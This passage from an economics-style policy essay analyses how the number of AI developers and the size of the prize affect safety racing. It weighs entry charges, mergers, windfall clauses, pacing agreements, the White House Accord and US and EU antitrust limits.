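The industry's history can't easily show whether rivals make developers less careful, because the number of developers rose over the same years as the power of their models, the money at stake and the attention of governments. Any of these could have changed how careful companies were. A larger prize could also explain both the new companies and any haste, a problem that Hill and Stein's study of structural biologists also leaves unresolved.

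Researchers could make a better comparison by measuring how long each developer tested its models before releasing them, or what share of its computing power it used for safety, both before and after xAI entered in 2023 or Inflection gave up its independence in 2024. If rivalry matters, the developers competing most closely with the newcomer should react most. Researchers would need records that companies seldom publish, and two events would be too few to rule out coincidence.

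An experiment could better isolate the effect of extra rivals by changing only the number of players. In the race game, the points shared in each round would have to rise in proportion to group size, so that safe development stayed equally profitable. A setback would also have to hurt everyone, as a catastrophe would. The researchers would still have to decide whether the final prize should grow with the group. If it stayed the same, each player could expect to win less as the group grew. If it grew, players might take more risks because of the larger prize rather than the extra rivals. Running the game both ways would show how much of any change in caution came from the prize.

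## Proposals to change the number of contenders or the prize

Reducing the number of AI contenders makes sense only if an extra contender does harm, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. Other proposals would shrink the prize for being first, or keep all the contenders and impose the same limit on speed or duty of care on each.

### Charging for entry

A charge on entry is the natural remedy for the waste described by Mankiw and Whinston's theorem. In the earlier example, seven firms enter when entry costs $1 million, although three would maximize total surplus. If the government adds a $2 million charge, a fourth firm would have to pay $3 million to enter and would earn only $2.56 million before that expense, so it stays out. Total surplus rises from $24.5 million to $27 million. The charge itself does not reduce the total because it is a transfer to the government and uses up no resources.

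The charge hurts buyers because the price rises from $3 to $4. Even if the government gave them all $6 million it collected, they would be slightly worse off than with seven firms. To set the right charge, the government would also need figures that AI developers seldom publish.

An entry charge is a poor way to reduce danger. It keeps out the firms that can least afford it, which are probably far behind, while the leaders continue to make one another hurry. A licence that requires safeguards would at least keep out careless firms rather than poor ones. But meeting its conditions also costs money, so it may still favour large companies.

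### Merging contenders

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments". In their model, when fewer firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on safety. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

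In the earlier invented example of the model, extra resources make firms slightly more careful when there are two of them but slightly less careful when there are eight, so a government would have to reduce the number of firms before supporting them.

Polborn's own earlier model, in which a merger from three contenders to two makes a catastrophe more likely, casts doubt on this advice. Regulators would have to know which model is more accurate before they approved the merger. A merger between the second and third contenders could also bring them level with the leader, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a tie is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public.

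### Promising to stop competing

A contender can also withdraw. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the promise works best when it comes from the leader's only close rival. Suppose three bitter rivals have publicly known capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The leader's safety equals its lead, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. But if the third team's capability is 0.55, the risk falls only to 75 percent.

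The promise is also vague. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success. When two companies are as close as OpenAI and Anthropic were in June 2026, each may think the other should stop. The promise also saves little of the money spent on duplicated research, since most of it is spent before anyone is close to AGI.

### Commitments that rivals believe

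A company can slow down without leaving the race. According to UChicago Harris, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors slow down too in response, and all of them can end up better off.

Self-interest supports only modest restraint in the two-firm version of the earlier example, where each firm spends 54 percent of its budget on speed. If one firm commits to 45 percent, the other cuts its share to 51 percent, the risk of doom falls from 27 to 24 percent, and the committed firm does slightly better than it would have without the commitment. If it commits to 27 percent, the risk falls to 20 percent, but the firm does worse than if it had stayed at 54 percent.

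In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small cut by one lab only if the commercial prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as large as each lab's other business, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller than that, rivals speed up. A cut by one lab is therefore less likely to spread when there are more labs.

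### A cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government project which puts safety before speed could lower the risk, even though it adds a contender. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could encourage private firms to be more careful, and that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

Suppose the earlier example also includes such a project, with half as many resources as all the private firms combined. The project spends 20 percent of its resources on speed, which gives it a 10 percent chance of causing doom if it gets to AGI first.

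| | 2 private firms | 8 private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doom without the project | 26.8% | 36.3% |
| Chance of doom with the project | 25.4% | 33.0% |
| Chance of doom if a private firm still wins | 28.2% | 36.1% |

The total risk falls in both cases because the careful project sometimes wins. With eight private firms, the project also makes them a little more careful, since they expect to lose from the race and a safer rival improves their prospects. With two, it makes them less careful because it might take a prize they expect to enjoy. The two firms would not become less careful if each expected to gain more than about $55 billion when the project succeeded safely, for instance by using its technology.

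The new resources also bring AGI forward, by about nine months if there are two private firms and four months if there are eight. A more serious worry is that the project might not stay cautious. Officials who feared falling behind another country, the danger described in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, could order it to hurry.

### A smaller prize

A **windfall clause** is a commitment by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and others proposed the idea in 2020, and Bova and colleagues later added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The clause makes losing less bad, because the losers place some value on the winner's donations.

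Suppose the winner donates a fraction *τ* of the prize, and firms think that a donation is *d* times as bad as a disaster, with *d* between 0 and 1. The clause then multiplies the enmity between firms by

(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, so lower enmity means more safety. The table applies this to a race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, assuming that *d* is 0.5.

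| Share of the prize donated | 0% | 50% | 80% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster | 80% | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Value of the race to the leader | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The leader gains from giving most of the prize away because it probably wouldn't survive to collect the whole prize. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join a pledge when the race is more dangerous, as it is with more competitors. In their main two-firm example, firms that don't yet know their capabilities benefit from pledging the entire prize if *d* is below about 0.4. With five firms, their formula gives a limit of about 0.67.

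The clause has no effect on safety if firms consider a donation as bad as a disaster, since the formula then equals 1. It also does little about firms' desire for power or scientific fame, which they cannot easily donate. A winner with extremely capable AI might also be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gives up profits alone. This makes a larger number of contenders a problem again, because they are less likely to all sign. If each contender had an independent 90 percent chance of signing, all would sign 73 percent of the time with three contenders but only 43 percent with eight.

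In Gan's model, cutting the prize by two-thirds lowers the risk with three labs from 75 to 49 percent. A smaller prize should also reduce waste by attracting fewer entrants, as Frank and Cook's tax does in the singing example. It could also discourage useful research, though a windfall clause limits this effect by leaving ordinary profits alone.

Legal liability would make an unsafe release more expensive, but Askell and colleagues noted that a company cannot pay more than it owns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a partial answer. A company cannot predict how badly a misaligned system would fail, so precautions against accidents whose damages it could pay also make larger disasters less likely.

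### A common rule

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. He did not ask for a complete halt, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. The first of his three steps would place outside evaluators, such as METR, inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. The other two are global cooperation and industry coordination on the pace of progress, the news agency ANI reported. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

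Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier companies would work best because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Gan's calculations support him on this point.

| Limit on capability research | Risk if one lab follows it | Risk if all three follow it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (labs use 50% of their computing power) | 75% | 75% |
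| 10% of computing power | 68% | 52% |
| 5% of computing power | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% of computing power | 57% | 6% |

A lab that nearly stops its capability research reduces the risk by only 27 percent as much as it would if its rivals had to do the same. Its rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, but they remain dangerous. A much milder common rule, which delayed all three labs by no more than a year, would lower the risk to 47 percent, compared with 57 percent when one lab nearly stops alone.

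The main difficulty is cheating. When all labs slow down equally, none loses its place, but a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its chance of winning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that two equally advanced firms can both pause without an outside enforcer while their capabilities are only slightly above the safe level, but that both race once they are further beyond it. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep if companies make it early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that inspections slow the race at first but make it unstable near the end, when one company may try to break away.

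### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence binds its signatories to no limit on speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Gan describes its four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- a team inside the company that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
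- a committee of the board, also independent, that reviews what the others find

The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, since each lab gains as much as before from getting ahead. Suppose that audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. In the model, the labs feel safer and raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from their customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

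A fall of 21 points is still about as large as the effect of removing the third lab, so audits could be valuable even if they slowed nobody down. But the accord does not set a level of safety spending. Gan's conclusion about speed also assumes that the audits never delay a model. An auditor who could hold back a release would affect speed too, but this accord leaves that decision to the companies.

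### What competition law allows

Companies that agree with each other to slow down may violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. The act forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to develop fewer products or to develop them later. Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to cause legal trouble.

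Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department said that companies were unlikely to face problems for sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of such projects against the harm to competition, rather than condemn them automatically.

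Companies have had little other official guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article.

American officials have been skeptical of requests for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion it was suspicious for companies to seek both regulation and an exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one just to talk about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request from AI companies for an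 exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law already allowed some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. According to Mondaq, the department was also reportedly considering new guidance. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited experts to debate whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. By then, a lawsuit had already accused leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

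European authorities seem no more welcoming. The European Union's antitrust chief said in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust systems, they agreed to do no more than the law required. The carmakers limited an improvement that benefited the public, whereas AI companies would say they were limiting a danger. But a slowdown would also delay better products, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either side.

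John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks companies would have done better to propose common safety procedures, with delays as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues instead that preventing a catastrophe increases output. A speed limit set by law would largely avoid this dispute, because companies would not need to make an agreement with one another.

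### The case for more contenders

The most familiar reason to keep many firms is to avoid **monopoly prices**. Goldstein and Salib explain that firms with market power can charge too much or offer poor quality. Narechania and Sitaraman have proposed that the government regulate AI prices, finance competitors or create a public alternative. Goldstein and Salib prefer to do nothing for now, since competition is strong and price controls could discourage innovation.

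A public developer could in principle restrain prices and reduce danger, but the two aims conflict. To take customers from private firms, it would need models nearly as good as the best, but developing them cautiously may mean falling behind.

Mergers, entry charges and promises to withdraw all raise prices. They also concentrate power, which Forethought considers one of the main dangers of a single project. Customers also come to depend on fewer systems, so one fault can disrupt more services at once.

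A common rule does not itself change the number of suppliers. In Gan's model, it moves computing power from research to serving customers, though customers then wait longer for better models. But it can protect the leaders. Complying with a rule costs money, and much of that cost is the same for small companies as for large ones, so the rule acts partly as a charge on entry. A limit on research also stops a company that is behind from catching up by working harder. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Exempting developers whose models are clearly below the dangerous level would meet part of this objection, but it would not satisfy companies just behind the leaders.

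**Foreign rivals** are the hardest problem for a domestic rule. Forethought argues that the United States has less reason to race when its lead over China is larger, and a rule that slows only American companies would shrink that lead. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a one-year delay could eliminate the lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. They might, since some of them learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much. Reducing the number of American contenders doesn't solve the problem of foreign rivals either. Forethought thinks that a single Western project might reduce racing among Western developers only a little, since well-regulated rivals could also compete to be safe.

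A windfall clause does better on prices and power because it keeps several suppliers and spreads the largest gains. It would still not bind foreign companies that refused to sign, and if the clause required every competitor's signature, their refusal would keep it from ever taking effect. Required safety spending also keeps several suppliers, but it takes computing power from other uses, which could reduce a country's lead.

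A cautious public developer does not need an exemption from competition law or the consent of any rival, and it adds a supplier. In the example above, it lowers the risk even if private firms become slightly less careful. Its advantages depend on the government keeping it cautious and on outsiders being able to check its power. Among the proposals that slow everyone, an international limit enforced by inspections would best address the objection about foreign rivals. But governments would have to agree on the limit, and it would have to hold in the final stage, when the incentive to cheat is strongest.
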